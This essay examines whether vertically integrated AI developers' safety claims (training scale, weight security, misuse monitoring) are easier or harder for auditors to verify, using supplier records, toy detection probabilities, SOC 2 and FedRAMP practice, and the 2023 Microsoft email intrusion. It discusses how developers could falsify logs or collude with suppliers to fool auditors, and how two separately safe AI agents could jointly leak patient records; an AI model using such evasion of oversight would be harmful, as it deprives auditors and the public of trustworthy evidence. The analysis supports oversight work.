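# Does vertical integration make an AI developer's safety claims easier or harder to verify?

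## The parts of an AI system and the claims made about it

Vertical integration means one firm owns several successive stages in making and selling a product, rather than buying some of them from suppliers. In artificial intelligence (AI), these stages, together called the AI stack, run from computer chips to the chat window or programming tool a customer uses. Google owns nearly all of its stack, while OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, rents much of its computing power and also sells through other companies' clouds.

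Integrated and non-integrated developers both make safety claims about how large a model they have trained, how well they guard it and how closely they watch for misuse. Auditors, regulators and customers want to verify these claims, which means confirming them with evidence that the developer cannot freely shape. A supplier's delivery records may qualify, but a developer's press release does not. Whether vertical integration makes verification easier or harder therefore depends heavily on who holds the evidence at each layer.

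### The layers behind one request

When a programmer at an insurance company asks an AI model to find a fault in billing software, the answer arrives in seconds but depends on months or years of earlier work. A designer drew up specialised chips and a manufacturer made them. Another firm, or the same one, built a data centre, filled it with those chips and connected it to power. A developer then trained the model there, using software that adjusted a vast set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model predicted text and code well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so they are what a thief would want. The developer or a customer may also have fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour.

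Other layers are used only when the programmer presses enter. A host is a firm that runs the model on its computers and answers requests that customers' software sends through an API (application programming interface). A reseller, which sells access to a model that another firm developed or hosts, may stand between the customer and the host. The application is the program on the programmer's screen. Filters, monitoring, identity checks and account bans can be applied at any of these points and are together called deployment controls.

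Which firm handles each step of the request depends on the product the insurer bought. If the programmer types the question into Grok, SpaceX does almost everything. It receives the request, runs the model on its own infrastructure and keeps the log. SpaceX, a rocket maker, acquired xAI, the developer of the Grok model family, in February 2026.

If the insurer has an account with OpenAI instead, OpenAI receives the request and can log it, but the machines that process it may belong to Microsoft or another cloud company. That company has its own records, such as when the machines were busy and who had access to the building.

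The insurer might also buy the same OpenAI technology from Amazon. Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, can send its requests to Amazon Bedrock, a service through which Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, sells models from several developers. Bedrock processes all customer data on this route, according to OpenAI (2026), which launched it as a limited preview in April. Amazon therefore receives the request and runs the model, and the agreement between the two companies determines how much of the traffic OpenAI sees. Software agents carry out long tasks by themselves, and records of their actions may be kept elsewhere. The Decoder reported that OpenAI-powered agents on AWS log every action and run inside the customer's own environment, while Bedrock does the computing.

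Last, the insurer could choose a model whose developer has published the weights, as the Chinese company Moonshot AI does with its Kimi models. The programmer's request might then go to a small hosting company that has downloaded Kimi, and Moonshot would receive nothing. The host may not own its machines either. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* describes startups that lease computing from cloud firms and resell it, some of which have begun to buy chips because they cannot get enough capacity. On that route, at least three firms handle the request.

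### Which firms are integrated, and where

A layer of an AI stack is integrated when the developer runs it and modular when another firm runs it under contract. An integrated developer owns or runs most layers of its stack. In a modular stack, separate firms run the layers and contracts link them. Few developers are fully integrated or fully modular.

One company can own a layer while another runs it. James noted in Tom's Hardware in early 2026 that OpenAI owned no data centres but had design authority over every campus it occupied and a programme to develop its own chip. Who runs a layer usually matters more for verification than who owns it, because the operator's staff and machines produce the logs.

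SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the fullest account of an integrated developer. The document, which SpaceX filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public, describes "a highly vertically integrated AI platform". SpaceX owns and operates the COLOSSUS and COLOSSUS II data centres in and around Memphis, which together supply about one gigawatt of computing power. It trains Grok and sells it through its own subscriptions and API, and through the social network X, which it also owns. As of June 2026, its integration did not extend to chips. Terafab, a chip-making project with Tesla and Intel, was only a general framework, and the partners had not yet settled any specific project under it.

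Google's integration extends further down, to the design of its own AI processors, called TPUs, though other companies manufacture them. It trains the Gemini models and offers them through its own cloud and consumer products. It is still adding data centres. *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026) reported Google's plan for a $17 billion site in Wyoming. But other developers also use TPUs, including Anthropic for its Claude models.

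Anthropic is modular at the bottom of its stack, where it buys computing from other firms, and partly modular at the top, where other firms resell its models. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, counted at least $269 billion of computing commitments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which are also resellers. Other totals include more contracts. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* covers agreements with SpaceX, Google and others, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put all the commitments at roughly $800 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's part alone includes more than $100 billion of chips and cloud services over a decade, and Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $74 billion on paper in April. Because Amazon is Anthropic's supplier, reseller and part owner, an auditor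 who asks it for independent evidence about Anthropic is asking a firm that has a lot to lose if the evidence is bad.

Anthropic also rents a data centre from SpaceX. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that SpaceX rented out Colossus 1 for $1.25 billion a month after delays and mismatched chips hampered efforts to link the site with its other data centres. The same building is therefore part of an integrated stack when SpaceX uses it and a modular one when Anthropic does. This is the main reason to judge integration layer by layer, and sometimes site by site.

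OpenAI has chosen a similar position and calls its approach to computing "intentionally partner-centric". The largest piece is Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre programme for which OpenAI names Oracle, SoftBank and CoreWeave as partners. The first site, in Abilene, Texas, was running at about 0.6 gigawatts in April 2026, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), and six more US sites were under construction. Until recently, OpenAI was also closely tied to one cloud for selling its products. An amended agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI (2026) published in April keeps Microsoft as the primary cloud partner but lets OpenAI serve all its products through any provider. For example, customers who buy Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing agents, from Amazon get it from Bedrock, while those who buy it directly get it from Microsoft's Azure, according to *OpenAI Tracks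 Agent States on AWS*.

Moonshot is modular in a different way. It trains its models and sells access to them, but once it has published the weights, any firm with enough chips can host them without asking. The host needs no contract with Moonshot to run the model, so Moonshot may have no right to see the host's records and may not even know which firms are hosts.

Nearly all of this is based on what the companies have written about themselves. A share prospectus is stronger evidence than a blog post, because securities law punishes false statements to investors. But SpaceX's prospectus has the standard notice on its cover that the SEC has not judged its accuracy.

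### What developers claim

Claims about training concern how a developer made the model, such as "we ran no larger model than the one we have disclosed". A government that sets extra duties for models above a certain size would want to confirm that claim, and so would a rival that had agreed to a limit. Developers more often claim large scale. SpaceX told investors that it was the first company to deploy a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster". One visit to Memphis and a look at the power supply would do much to confirm that, because the evidence is in one place. "We ran no larger model" is much harder to confirm, since a single undisclosed run anywhere would make it false. The checker has to account for all the computing the developer could have used, which for Anthropic includes at least the machines belonging to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX.

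A security claim should specify what a developer has protected and from whom. "The weights are secure" is too vague to test, but an assessor can test whether the weights are protected against a criminal group with stolen employee passwords by trying to steal them as that group would. A claim of protection against a large state's intelligence service would need far stronger evidence. The claim also has to cover every copy of the weights, because a thief would target the least protected one. When Bedrock serves an OpenAI model, for example, a working copy has to be on machines that Amazon runs. Once Moonshot has published Kimi's weights, claims about keeping them secret no longer apply.

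A developer might say of its deployment controls, "we monitor misuse on every channel". Anthropic's customers, for example, can use its models directly or through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. If one of those clouds had no monitoring, such a claim would be false, even if monitoring on Anthropic's own API were excellent. Checking the claim requires a full list of channels and, for each one, evidence of which requests the monitor examined, what it flagged, and what happened to the accounts involved.

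### Who does the checking

An auditor is an outside professional who examines a firm and signs an opinion, usually under a contract with that firm. The auditor sees what the contract allows and cannot force anyone to hand over a document, but can refuse to sign or say openly that some evidence was missing. Access varies a great deal, and a proposed four-step scale, the AI Assurance Levels, grades how much confidence an audit of an AI developer gives. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as accepting embedded evaluators, outside testers who work within the company and could see far more than an accountant who visits once a year. But Anthropic's permission does not extend to its supplier Amazon. To inspect a supplier, an auditor needs the supplier's agreement or a term in the developer's contract with the supplier that provides for it.

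A regulator can go further because it can legally require answers and punish false ones, within its own subject and territory. For example, on 28 May 2026 Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, publicly described the Anthropic arrangement as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice on either side. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) recounts that SEC staff asked SpaceX the next day whether it had considered filing the agreements. SpaceX's case for leaving them unfiled rested on how soon either side could leave. In October Anthropic filed amended terms, which set the price at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity and allowed no notice before January 2027. Because the deal involved two companies that both had to answer to the SEC, outsiders could compare two accounts of it. Those accounts cover money and dates but not what Anthropic runs on the machines, which a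 securities regulator would seldom have reason to ask about.

Local officials see building plans and electricity connections, which can be used to estimate how much computing a site could hold, but some data-centre builders have officials sign agreements to keep construction details secret. Deutscher reported that in November 2026 OpenAI pledged to stop using such agreements and to publish its plans before construction starts, with an exception for security information and trade secrets.

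The customer sees the most of the product and the least of the developer's internal workings. Our insurer has its own requests, the answers, the bills and the contract. It can send the same test question every week and notice if the answers change. It will often also receive a SOC 2 report, which is an accountant's report on a service provider's controls for security and related matters. It can compel only what its contract allows, but it can also leave. The threat of leaving is real in this market. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasted Anthropic's long commitments to its suppliers with customers who can leave at any time. A large bank could use that threat to get an audit right written into its contract, but a firm with twenty employees probably could not.

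### A verified claim and a safe system

Confirming a claim about an AI system does not by itself show that the system is safe. A developer might prove that it trained no model above a given size, but a smaller model it trained might still help a criminal write malicious software. An auditor can confirm that a monitor runs on every channel without learning how much misuse the monitor misses. A system can be safe even if nobody outside the company can confirm it.

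Anyone with the hardware can download the weights of Moonshot's Kimi, examine them and run any test they like, so claims about what the published model does are unusually easy to check. But because the weights are public, Moonshot cannot watch for misuse on other firms' machines or withdraw the model if something goes wrong. OpenAI and its hosts can monitor OpenAI's unpublished models and switch them off, but outsiders have to work much harder to find out what is running.

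The table below lists the layers that matter most to each kind of claim. The firm that runs a layer normally holds the evidence about it, though a contract can give another firm a copy. Even when a developer is integrated, outsiders such as its chip or electricity suppliers hold some evidence.

| Claim | Layer | Evidence | Holder in an integrated stack | Holder in a modular stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
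| Training: "we ran no larger model" | Chips | Purchase and delivery records | Developer, plus any outside chip supplier | Each cloud firm, for its own chips |
| Training | Data centres | Power use, machine activity | Developer, plus any outside power company | Each data-centre operator, for its own sites |
| Training | Training | Logs of each training run | Developer | Developer |
| Security: "the weights are protected against this class of thief" | Data centres | Entry records, staff checks | Developer | Data-centre operator |
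| Security | Model weights | List of copies, access logs | Developer | Developer and every host with a copy |
| Deployment controls: "misuse is monitored on every channel" | Fine-tuning | Training examples, tests before and after | Developer | The firm that did the fine-tuning |
| Deployment controls | Hosting | Requests, answers, filter results | Developer | Host |
| Deployment controls | Resale | Customers' identities, account bans | Developer | Reseller |
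| Deployment controls | Application | End users' identities and complaints | Developer | The firm that built the application |

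## Why splitting a system among firms both hides and reveals false claims

When an AI stack is split among several firms, an auditor needs evidence from more firms, and any of them may fail to supply it. But those firms also keep records that a dishonest developer cannot rewrite, which makes the auditor's work easier. This section compares the two effects using probabilities invented to illustrate the reasoning.

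### Getting evidence from every firm

To confirm that misuse monitoring covers every channel through which Anthropic sells its models, an auditor needs adequate evidence from four companies: Anthropic and the three clouds that resell the models. Suppose each company provides it with probability q, independently of the others. The chance of getting it from all n companies is then q^n. If q is 0.9, that chance is 0.90 for one company and 0.66 for four. With four companies, the auditor would therefore be unable to check the whole claim about one time in three, even though each is as likely to provide adequate evidence as the single company was.

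In practice, the outside firms may be less helpful. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes an "accountability horizon", meaning that a firm can see little of an AI supply chain beyond its own contract partners. An insurer that buys a model through a reseller can question the reseller but may not know which host runs the model. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that suppliers also keep what they know about risks to themselves, most likely to protect commercial secrets. Some suppliers do not know that they have created a risk, so they could answer an auditor honestly and still leave out the most important fact.

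A stack can also depend on far more than four outside parties. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) examines a reference stack of 48 open-source software projects, which have 4,664 direct dependencies and 11,508 indirect ones. Even if an auditor had a 0.99 chance of getting adequate evidence for each project, the chance of getting it for all 48 would be only 0.62. But integrated developers use open-source software too, and anyone can read the code without a supplier's permission. Much of it is also irrelevant to a claim about, say, misuse monitoring, so n should include only the parties on which the claim depends.

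### Comparing a developer's account with other firms' records

Suppose a developer leaves a large training project out of the logs it gives an auditor. Two cloud companies billed the developer for machine time on the project, and a contractor supplied training data, so three outside firms have records that conflict with the logs. Let d be the chance that the auditor obtains a given one of these records and compares it with the developer's account. If there are m such records, the chance of missing them all is (1−d)^m, so the chance of catching the lie is 1−(1−d)^m. If d is 0.3 and m is 3, that chance is 0.66. If the developer had done all the work itself and held all the records, the chance of catching the lie this way would be 0.

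*AS 1105*, the PCAOB's evidence standard for financial auditors of US listed companies, treats evidence from a knowledgeable independent source as generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company. If the company passes on an outside firm's electronic records, the auditor must consider whether the company changed them. A cloud bill is therefore better evidence if the cloud provider sends it straight to the auditor.

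Tax returns show how much outside records can matter. Americans report their wages, which employers also report to the government, with 99 percent accuracy, according to Johnson in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*. For income with little or no outside reporting, such as some farm and rental income, the misreporting rate is about 55 percent. But employers also withhold tax from wages, which explains part of the difference. The IRS, the US tax agency, finds that compliance is higher with outside reporting and higher still when tax is also withheld. AI auditors have no equivalent of withholding, so outside records alone would probably help them less than the wage figure suggests.

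Most integrated developers face a detection chance above 0, because their own staff can also reveal a lie. *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, 2015) uses the same formula to explain why large firms seldom cheat on tax. In its model, each of N employees who know the true accounts has a small chance of revealing them through a mistake, a quarrel with the employer or a guilty conscience. If that chance were 1 percent, a firm with 107 such employees would face a detection chance of 0.66 even without outside records. If only ten people knew, it would be about 0.10. Kleven and colleagues point out that firms planning to cheat therefore have a reason to limit who knows. A developer would struggle to limit who knew about a training run that needed hundreds of engineers, but a few executives could keep quiet about a failed safety test.

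A developer might also switch to lying about something outsiders do not record. Kleven and colleagues describe a natural experiment in Ecuador, which Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal used to show that taxpayers can offset the effect of outside records by changing what they report on items that are harder to verify. Similarly, a developer might report its computing bills truthfully but misstate the results of its own safety tests, which no supplier would have on file.

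### Testing the assumptions

Both formulas assume that companies behave independently, but they may not. If one law firm advised all four companies on what to show auditors, they might all cooperate or all refuse. The chance of complete evidence would then be 0.90, the same as for a single company. If no two companies ever failed together, the chance would drop to 0.60, because their four 0.1 chances of failure would add up to 0.4.

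Independence matters more when the auditor is comparing records. If three firms all copy their figures from a feed that the developer supplies, three records are no better than one, and the chance of detection is at most 0.30.

One contract could also change the chances at every firm. A large developer could require all its cloud providers and resellers to open their records to its auditor, or a standard confidentiality clause could keep all those records closed. The table gives invented values for both cases.

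| Assumption | Chance of adequate evidence from all four firms | Chance that three outside records expose a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Firms behave independently (q = 0.9, d = 0.3) | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Firms all succeed or all fail together | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| A shared contract opens records (q = 0.98, d = 0.5) | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| A shared contract restricts records (q = 0.7, d = 0.1) | 0.24 | 0.27 |

With the helpful contract, four firms provide slightly better coverage than one firm did at 0.90. Contract terms may therefore matter more than the number of firms.

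Outside firms might also help the developer deceive the auditor. If there is a 0.2 chance that all three agree to support the false account, the chance of detection falls from 0.66 to 0.53. If each firm decides separately, with the same 0.2 chance of agreeing, it falls only to 0.56, because one honest firm may still expose the lie. PCAOB's *AS 2401*, the US standard on fraud in financial audits, warns that a third party may collude with management and send an auditor a false confirmation, which may persuade even an auditor who has done everything properly.

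Is 0.2 a reasonable figure? Amazon's financial ties to Anthropic give it a reason to go along with a false claim. Google also earns money from Anthropic, but its Gemini models compete with Claude, which gives it some reason to want a false claim exposed. Either company could protect Anthropic by refusing to open its records, without forging anything, and that would lower d.

Agreements to stay silent can also break down. In Kleven and colleagues' model, a firm pays no tax if everyone can commit to silence. But if the government pays informers a share of the money it recovers, and many people split the gains from cheating, at least one of them would earn more by informing. At a reward of 15 percent, the lowest rate in the US programme for large cases, the model predicts that cheating cannot last if seven or more people know about it. Companies may be harder to tempt than employees, because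 a cloud company that informed on one customer might scare off others.

### Why safe parts can make an unsafe whole

A system can be unsafe even when each of its parts passes its own tests. Suppose a hospital uses two AI agents from different firms. One can read patients' records but cannot send anything outside the hospital, while the other can send email but cannot read the records. Each agent would pass a test for leaks alone, but if they can exchange messages, together they can leak a patient's record.

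*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formally proves that two agents that are each unable to reach a forbidden capability can sometimes reach it together. The smallest case needs three capabilities, such as reading, sending and leaking, and one rule that reading and sending together make leaking possible. A diagram that links capabilities only in pairs cannot represent that rule, so a checker who relied on one would miss the danger. The proof rules out any general guarantee based on checking parts separately, but it does not show how often real systems fail this way.

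Conversely, strong controls elsewhere in a system can keep the risk low even when the model itself has worrying abilities, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They call it an "abstraction error" to draw a conclusion about the whole system from a test of one part.

When different firms supply a system's parts, it may be unclear who should test the combination. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* notes that risks from the interaction of several suppliers' technologies may not appear until the customer uses the system. In the hospital's case, neither supplier could have disclosed the leak unless it knew about the other's agent. If one developer had supplied both agents, it could have tested them together, and an auditor could have asked it for the results.

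But even an integrated developer does not control everything around its product. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues more broadly that safety is a property of the whole system in use, including the people and organisations around it. On that view, an auditor who had examined every layer of SpaceX's stack would still need to know how a hospital used Grok before calling the hospital's system safe.

### Making or buying, and who controls access

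Firms rarely choose between making and buying with auditors in mind. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) summarises the main economic explanations for the choice. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms do work themselves when that costs less than using the market. Renegotiating repeatedly with an outside supplier can cost more than hiring employees who agree to follow instructions. Oliver Williamson later stressed the danger of opportunism when one side has invested in something worth less to anyone else. For example, if an operator builds a data centre to suit one developer, the developer could demand a lower price once the building is finished, or the operator could hold back capacity when the developer needs it most. Contracts cannot anticipate every dispute, so one side may prefer to own the whole operation.

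Grossman and Hart assume that owning a supplier does not let a firm see more of what the supplier does, because the firm could carry out the same audit on a separate company. In their theory, ownership determines who decides matters that the contract leaves out. If a publisher wants an extra print run that its contract does not mention, the printer can refuse because it owns the press.

The same reasoning applies to audit evidence. Suppose an auditor asks for a new type of machine log. An integrated developer can tell its own staff to produce it. A developer that rents its machines under a five-year cloud contract, signed before anyone thought of such a log, must ask the cloud company, which can refuse or charge for it. However, if the integrated developer wants to withhold the log, there is no separate owner who might hand it over.

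How much this matters depends on how easily firms can write audit rights into contracts. Grossman and Hart disagree with Kenneth Arrow, who assumed that information passes more easily within a firm than between firms. But they accept that contracts may sometimes be unable to specify audit rights. In that case, ownership would affect what a firm can find out. This may apply to AI developers, because an auditor may need new kinds of evidence as models change.

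Modular developers may also leave less evidence with outsiders than one would expect. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) applies the make-or-buy question to AI firms and concludes that a firm accountable for a result will usually keep control of the evidence, review and final approval, even if it rents some computing. The cloud company would then have bills and usage data, but the developer would hold the documents explaining what the computing was for.

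### Honest mistakes and deliberate lies

If a software update at a reseller turns off a misuse filter unnoticed, the reseller has no reason to hide its logs, so an auditor who checks them can find the fault. The main danger is that the auditor never checks that reseller. An integrated developer reduces this risk because the auditor can get everything from one firm. Outside records can also help, since a mismatch between two firms' figures may be the first sign of a mistake.

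If the developer instead turned off the filter to save money and then altered the logs, the auditor might receive complete evidence from the developer and still reach the wrong conclusion. A modular stack is more useful here, provided that the auditor can get records directly from the other firms and those firms are not part of the deception. According to the PCAOB, the main difference between fraud and error is intent, and procedures that work well for finding errors may not find fraud.

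Brundage and colleagues apply this distinction to AI developers. Audits at the two lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels may find errors but are less likely to find fraud. Even audits at the third level cannot rule out collusion among several parties, and the fourth level calls for several audit teams with no shared dependencies.

When financial auditors suspect fraud, the PCAOB suggests that they make unannounced visits, interview staff, and question major customers and suppliers. An auditor of an integrated developer has fewer suppliers to question and would have to rely more on the visits and interviews.

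## How security audits handle a supplier's controls

Online services faced the supplier problem long before AI developers did. A payroll firm that keeps its records in a rented data centre cannot show that they are safe without evidence from the data centre's owner. Accountants developed standard ways to handle this, and the insurer from the earlier examples would encounter them when it asked an AI company for a SOC 2 report.

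### How a SOC 2 examination works

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules for SOC 2 reports, and only an accounting firm can sign one. Managers at the company under examination first write a description of the system that provides the service, and they are responsible for its contents, according to the audit firm Linford & Co. The AICPA has nine criteria for this description. Plante Moran's *AICPA releases new guidelines for SOC 2 reports* (2019) highlights two then-new criteria, which require the company to state its main promises to customers and to disclose system incidents.

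A company's description of its system largely determines what the auditor examines. Suppose a company that hosts AI models describes the servers that answer requests but leaves out a machine where its engineers keep copies of some requests for debugging. Unless the auditor notices the omission, nobody will test who can read the copies.

The company also chooses which standards the auditor will apply. AICPA's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* lists five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

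Next, the auditor examines the controls. In a type 1 examination, the auditor judges whether the company had designed suitable controls as of a single date. A type 2 examination covers a period, often six to twelve months, and the auditor also tests whether the controls worked throughout. For example, a company might promise to cancel the passwords of departing employees within a day. A type 1 auditor would check that a suitable procedure existed on 30 June. A type 2 auditor might pick 25 of the 200 people who left that year and check when each one lost access. If ten of the 200 had kept their passwords, a random sample of 25 would miss all ten about one time in four.

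The final report contains the description, a signed statement by the managers and the auditor's opinion. A type 2 report also lists each test and its result. The auditor records a failed test as an exception, but may still give a clean opinion if the other controls were enough to meet the criteria. A customer who reads only the opinion could therefore miss an exception, such as two former employees keeping their passwords for a month.

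Companies may share a SOC 2 report only with people who know enough about the system to understand the report, such as customers, business partners and some regulators. A journalist checking an AI developer's public security claim would normally not see it.

The value of a SOC 2 report also depends on the accountant who signs it. The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* describes software vendors that promise results within weeks or hours and refer customers to accounting firms that sign large numbers of reports. One auditor told the magazine that some firms' reports are identical except for the client's logo. The critics it quotes work for firms that compete with the cheaper ones, but the AICPA shares their concern. According to the same magazine's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, an accounting firm breaches professional standards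 if it uses the same risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for every client. In May 2026, the AICPA told peer reviewers, the accountants who check other firms' work, that looking at a single SOC 2 file is often not enough to reveal this. Where they see warning signs, they may compare several files, often about five.

In the best-known accusation, which remains unproven, an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a compliance startup, of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 reports, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). Delve disputed this and said the reports looked alike because they used standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*.

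### Leaving a supplier out or bringing it in

A company can handle a supplier's controls in a SOC 2 report in two ways. In a carve-out, the auditor does not test them, but the company must still describe what the supplier does, which types of control it expects the supplier to have, and how it monitors them. The auditor judges whether that monitoring is adequate, according to the accounting firm Schneider Downs. In an inclusive audit, the auditor also tests the supplier's controls and puts the results in the same report. The supplier's managers must sign their own statement, so the company needs their cooperation.

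Most companies choose the carve-out. Schellman's *Which SOC Method Should You Use?* (2022), drawing on the audit firm's two decades of this work, explains that suppliers usually have their own reports and want to avoid the trouble and expense of joining a customer's audit. Companies that choose the inclusive method usually have a small supplier with no report of its own. The big cloud companies, which AI developers depend on most, are therefore the least likely to join a customer's audit. A customer with enough bargaining power may still get inspection rights in its contract.

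Whichever method a company uses, it has to disclose that the supplier exists. The insurer can then ask for the supplier's report, but that report may have a carve-out of its own.

Each report also includes assumptions about controls that others operate. Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports* distinguishes controls that customers should operate from those that carved-out suppliers should operate. A host might assume that its customers keep their access codes secret and that its cloud provider keeps strangers out of its data centers. The host's auditor does not test either assumption.

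The AICPA's SOC for Cybersecurity examination is a less restrictive alternative that normally covers a company's whole security programme. Managers are responsible for every control in the programme, including those a third party operates, and must cover them all in their description. Companies can also publish the report. A developer could therefore use this examination to support a public claim about its security, although the developer can limit the scope to a single system or business unit.

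### Three clean reports and an untested control

Suppose the insurer buys a program that summarises medical claims. The program's maker sends each claim to a host, which runs the AI model on machines rented from a cloud company. The maker promises to delete every claim after 30 days. All three firms have clean type 2 reports, but the maker's report carves out the host, and the host's report carves out the cloud company.

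| Report | What the auditor tested | What the report assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Program's maker | It deletes claims from its own database after 30 days | The host deletes its copies |
| Host | It deletes copies after 30 days for customers who turn on that setting | The customer turns on the setting |
| Cloud company | It wipes disks before it reuses them | The host deletes files it no longer needs |

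The program's maker never turned on the setting, so the host has kept every claim since the insurer signed up. No auditor tested the setting in that customer account. All three opinions could still be correct, because each auditor tested what its client had described.

The program's maker should have caught the mistake, since a carve-out obliges it to monitor the host. Schellman advises companies to go through the customer controls listed in a supplier's report and check that they operate each one. But if the monitoring procedure only requires an employee to read the host's report once a year, the auditor may confirm that somebody read it and learn nothing about the setting. Also, if the period covered by the host's report ends in June and the maker's ends in December, the host's controls may have gone untested for half a year.

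An inclusive audit of the maker and the host would probably have found the old claims, because one auditor could have followed a claim from the insurer's screen to the host's disks. An auditor could do the same at an integrated developer that ran the program, the model and the machines, without another firm's permission. But the developer writes the description of its own system and could leave out the storage that holds the copies. Nothing in its report would then point the insurer to that storage, whereas a carve-out would at least name a supplier to ask about.

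### Inherited controls in FedRAMP

FedRAMP, a US government programme set up in 2011, reviews the security of cloud services so that many federal agencies can rely on the same review. A software firm that runs its product on a cloud FedRAMP has already authorised can list some controls in its security plan as inherited from that cloud. The firm might inherit the guards and locks at the data centre, share responsibility for encryption with the cloud, and manage its own employees' passwords. Its assessor would concentrate on the controls that the firm operates at least in part.

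This is stricter than an ordinary carve-out because the plan assigns responsibility for each control and the cloud has to meet a common government standard. However, every service that inherits a control depends on the quality of the original review.

In 2026, ProPublica used internal documents and interviews with current and former officials and contractors to examine FedRAMP's review of GCC High, a Microsoft cloud service for sensitive government data. The Justice Department had approved the service for its own use in early 2020. FedRAMP's reviewers then asked for diagrams showing where Microsoft encrypted data as it moved between servers. After 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, they still did not have what they had asked for, and FedRAMP ended the process in October 2023. A new team restarted it the next year and reviewed only two of the many services in GCC High. The team's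 summary described a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

FedRAMP nevertheless authorised GCC High on 26 December 2024, with conditions. One reason the team gave was that several agencies already used the service and a refusal would affect them. Microsoft acknowledged the long dispute but told ProPublica that it had supplied comprehensive documentation, and its representative blamed the lack of a standard for the diagrams. Microsoft also points out that officials at each agency make the final decision to accept the risk, and that cloud providers must keep reporting on their security after authorisation. But ProPublica found that agencies often lack the staff for a thorough review. An agency that chooses GCC High because the Justice Department did may therefore be relying on a review that nobody completed.

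Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain some government systems, including GCC High. It acknowledged that the written security plan it gave the Justice Department did not mention foreign engineers, but said it had told officials about them before 2020. A department employee said officials learned of the arrangement from ProPublica. Microsoft has since stopped using those engineers on government systems. The case shows that a long, formal review can miss an important fact if the company leaves it out of its own description.

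Under FedRAMP, as with SOC 2, the company under review hires and pays the outside assessor. The General Services Administration, which houses FedRAMP, told ProPublica that this creates no inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet ethical and contractual standards.

### When one company held the logs

In 2023, hackers broke into a Microsoft email service that already had FedRAMP authorisation. Microsoft ran the service, the system that confirmed users' identities and the logs of both, so the case is a useful test of how well outsiders can check an integrated company. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government body, interviewed 20 organisations for its unusually detailed *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), and Microsoft cooperated fully.

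When someone logs in to Microsoft's email, an identity system issues a token that the email service accepts as proof of who the user is. Microsoft signs the tokens with secret keys. A group that investigators linked to China obtained one of these keys, created in 2016, and used it to forge tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it open business and government mailboxes too. The group entered mailboxes at 22 organisations and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

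A Microsoft customer, the State Department, discovered the intrusion in June 2023, when an alert that staff called "Big Yellow Taxi" flagged unusual access to mailboxes. The alert used a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence, which few if any of the other victims had. The licence would not have been enough without the three years the department had spent learning what normal access looked like. The flagged access could have passed for ordinary activity, and the same rule had raised false alarms before, but the analysts investigated anyway.

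Once Microsoft knew about the stolen key, having all the records in one place helped it trace the hackers' activity. It had cancelled the key, so any further use had to be the hackers' work, and it could search its own systems for that use. Only Microsoft could identify most of the victims. A company with only part of the records might have needed several other firms to help with the search.

Microsoft could not establish how or when the hackers had obtained the key. It investigated 46 theories but lacked the logs to settle the question. In September 2023, it said publicly that the key had most probably come from a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when software fails. Microsoft realised soon afterwards that it had no evidence of a dump containing the key, but it did not correct the statement until March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about it. Customers were left with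 the uncorrected explanation for those six months, and no outside company had records that could have contradicted it.

The victims had similar trouble checking what had happened to them. The Commerce Department asked Microsoft for past logs, but Microsoft had not collected the detailed ones for customers without the premium licence. Microsoft first told the department the hackers had got in on 21 June, but logs later showed they had been there since 6 June. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre could not fully verify Microsoft's account of earlier activity because the British victims also lacked the detailed logs.

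One useful piece of evidence did come from another firm, an American hosting company that had rented the hackers a server. The US government used legal process to get a copy of the server's disk, and the State Department later found another compromised account by analysing the copy.

An audit might not have prevented the intrusion. Microsoft had stopped replacing its consumer signing keys in 2021, after a manual replacement caused a large outage, and had no automatic warning that a key was too old. An auditor who asked for the age of every active key could have spotted the problem. But the Board found that the government's security requirements for cloud services did not consistently demand good practice in managing keys or issuing tokens, so an auditor who followed them could have passed Microsoft without asking about the age of its keys.

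The Board's recommendations would give outsiders more evidence. Cloud companies would log all access to customers' data, including their own access, keep the logs for at least six months and give them to customers free. They would keep logs of access to signing keys for at least two years after a key expires. The government's cybersecurity agency would check the largest providers every year and say publicly if one refused to answer.

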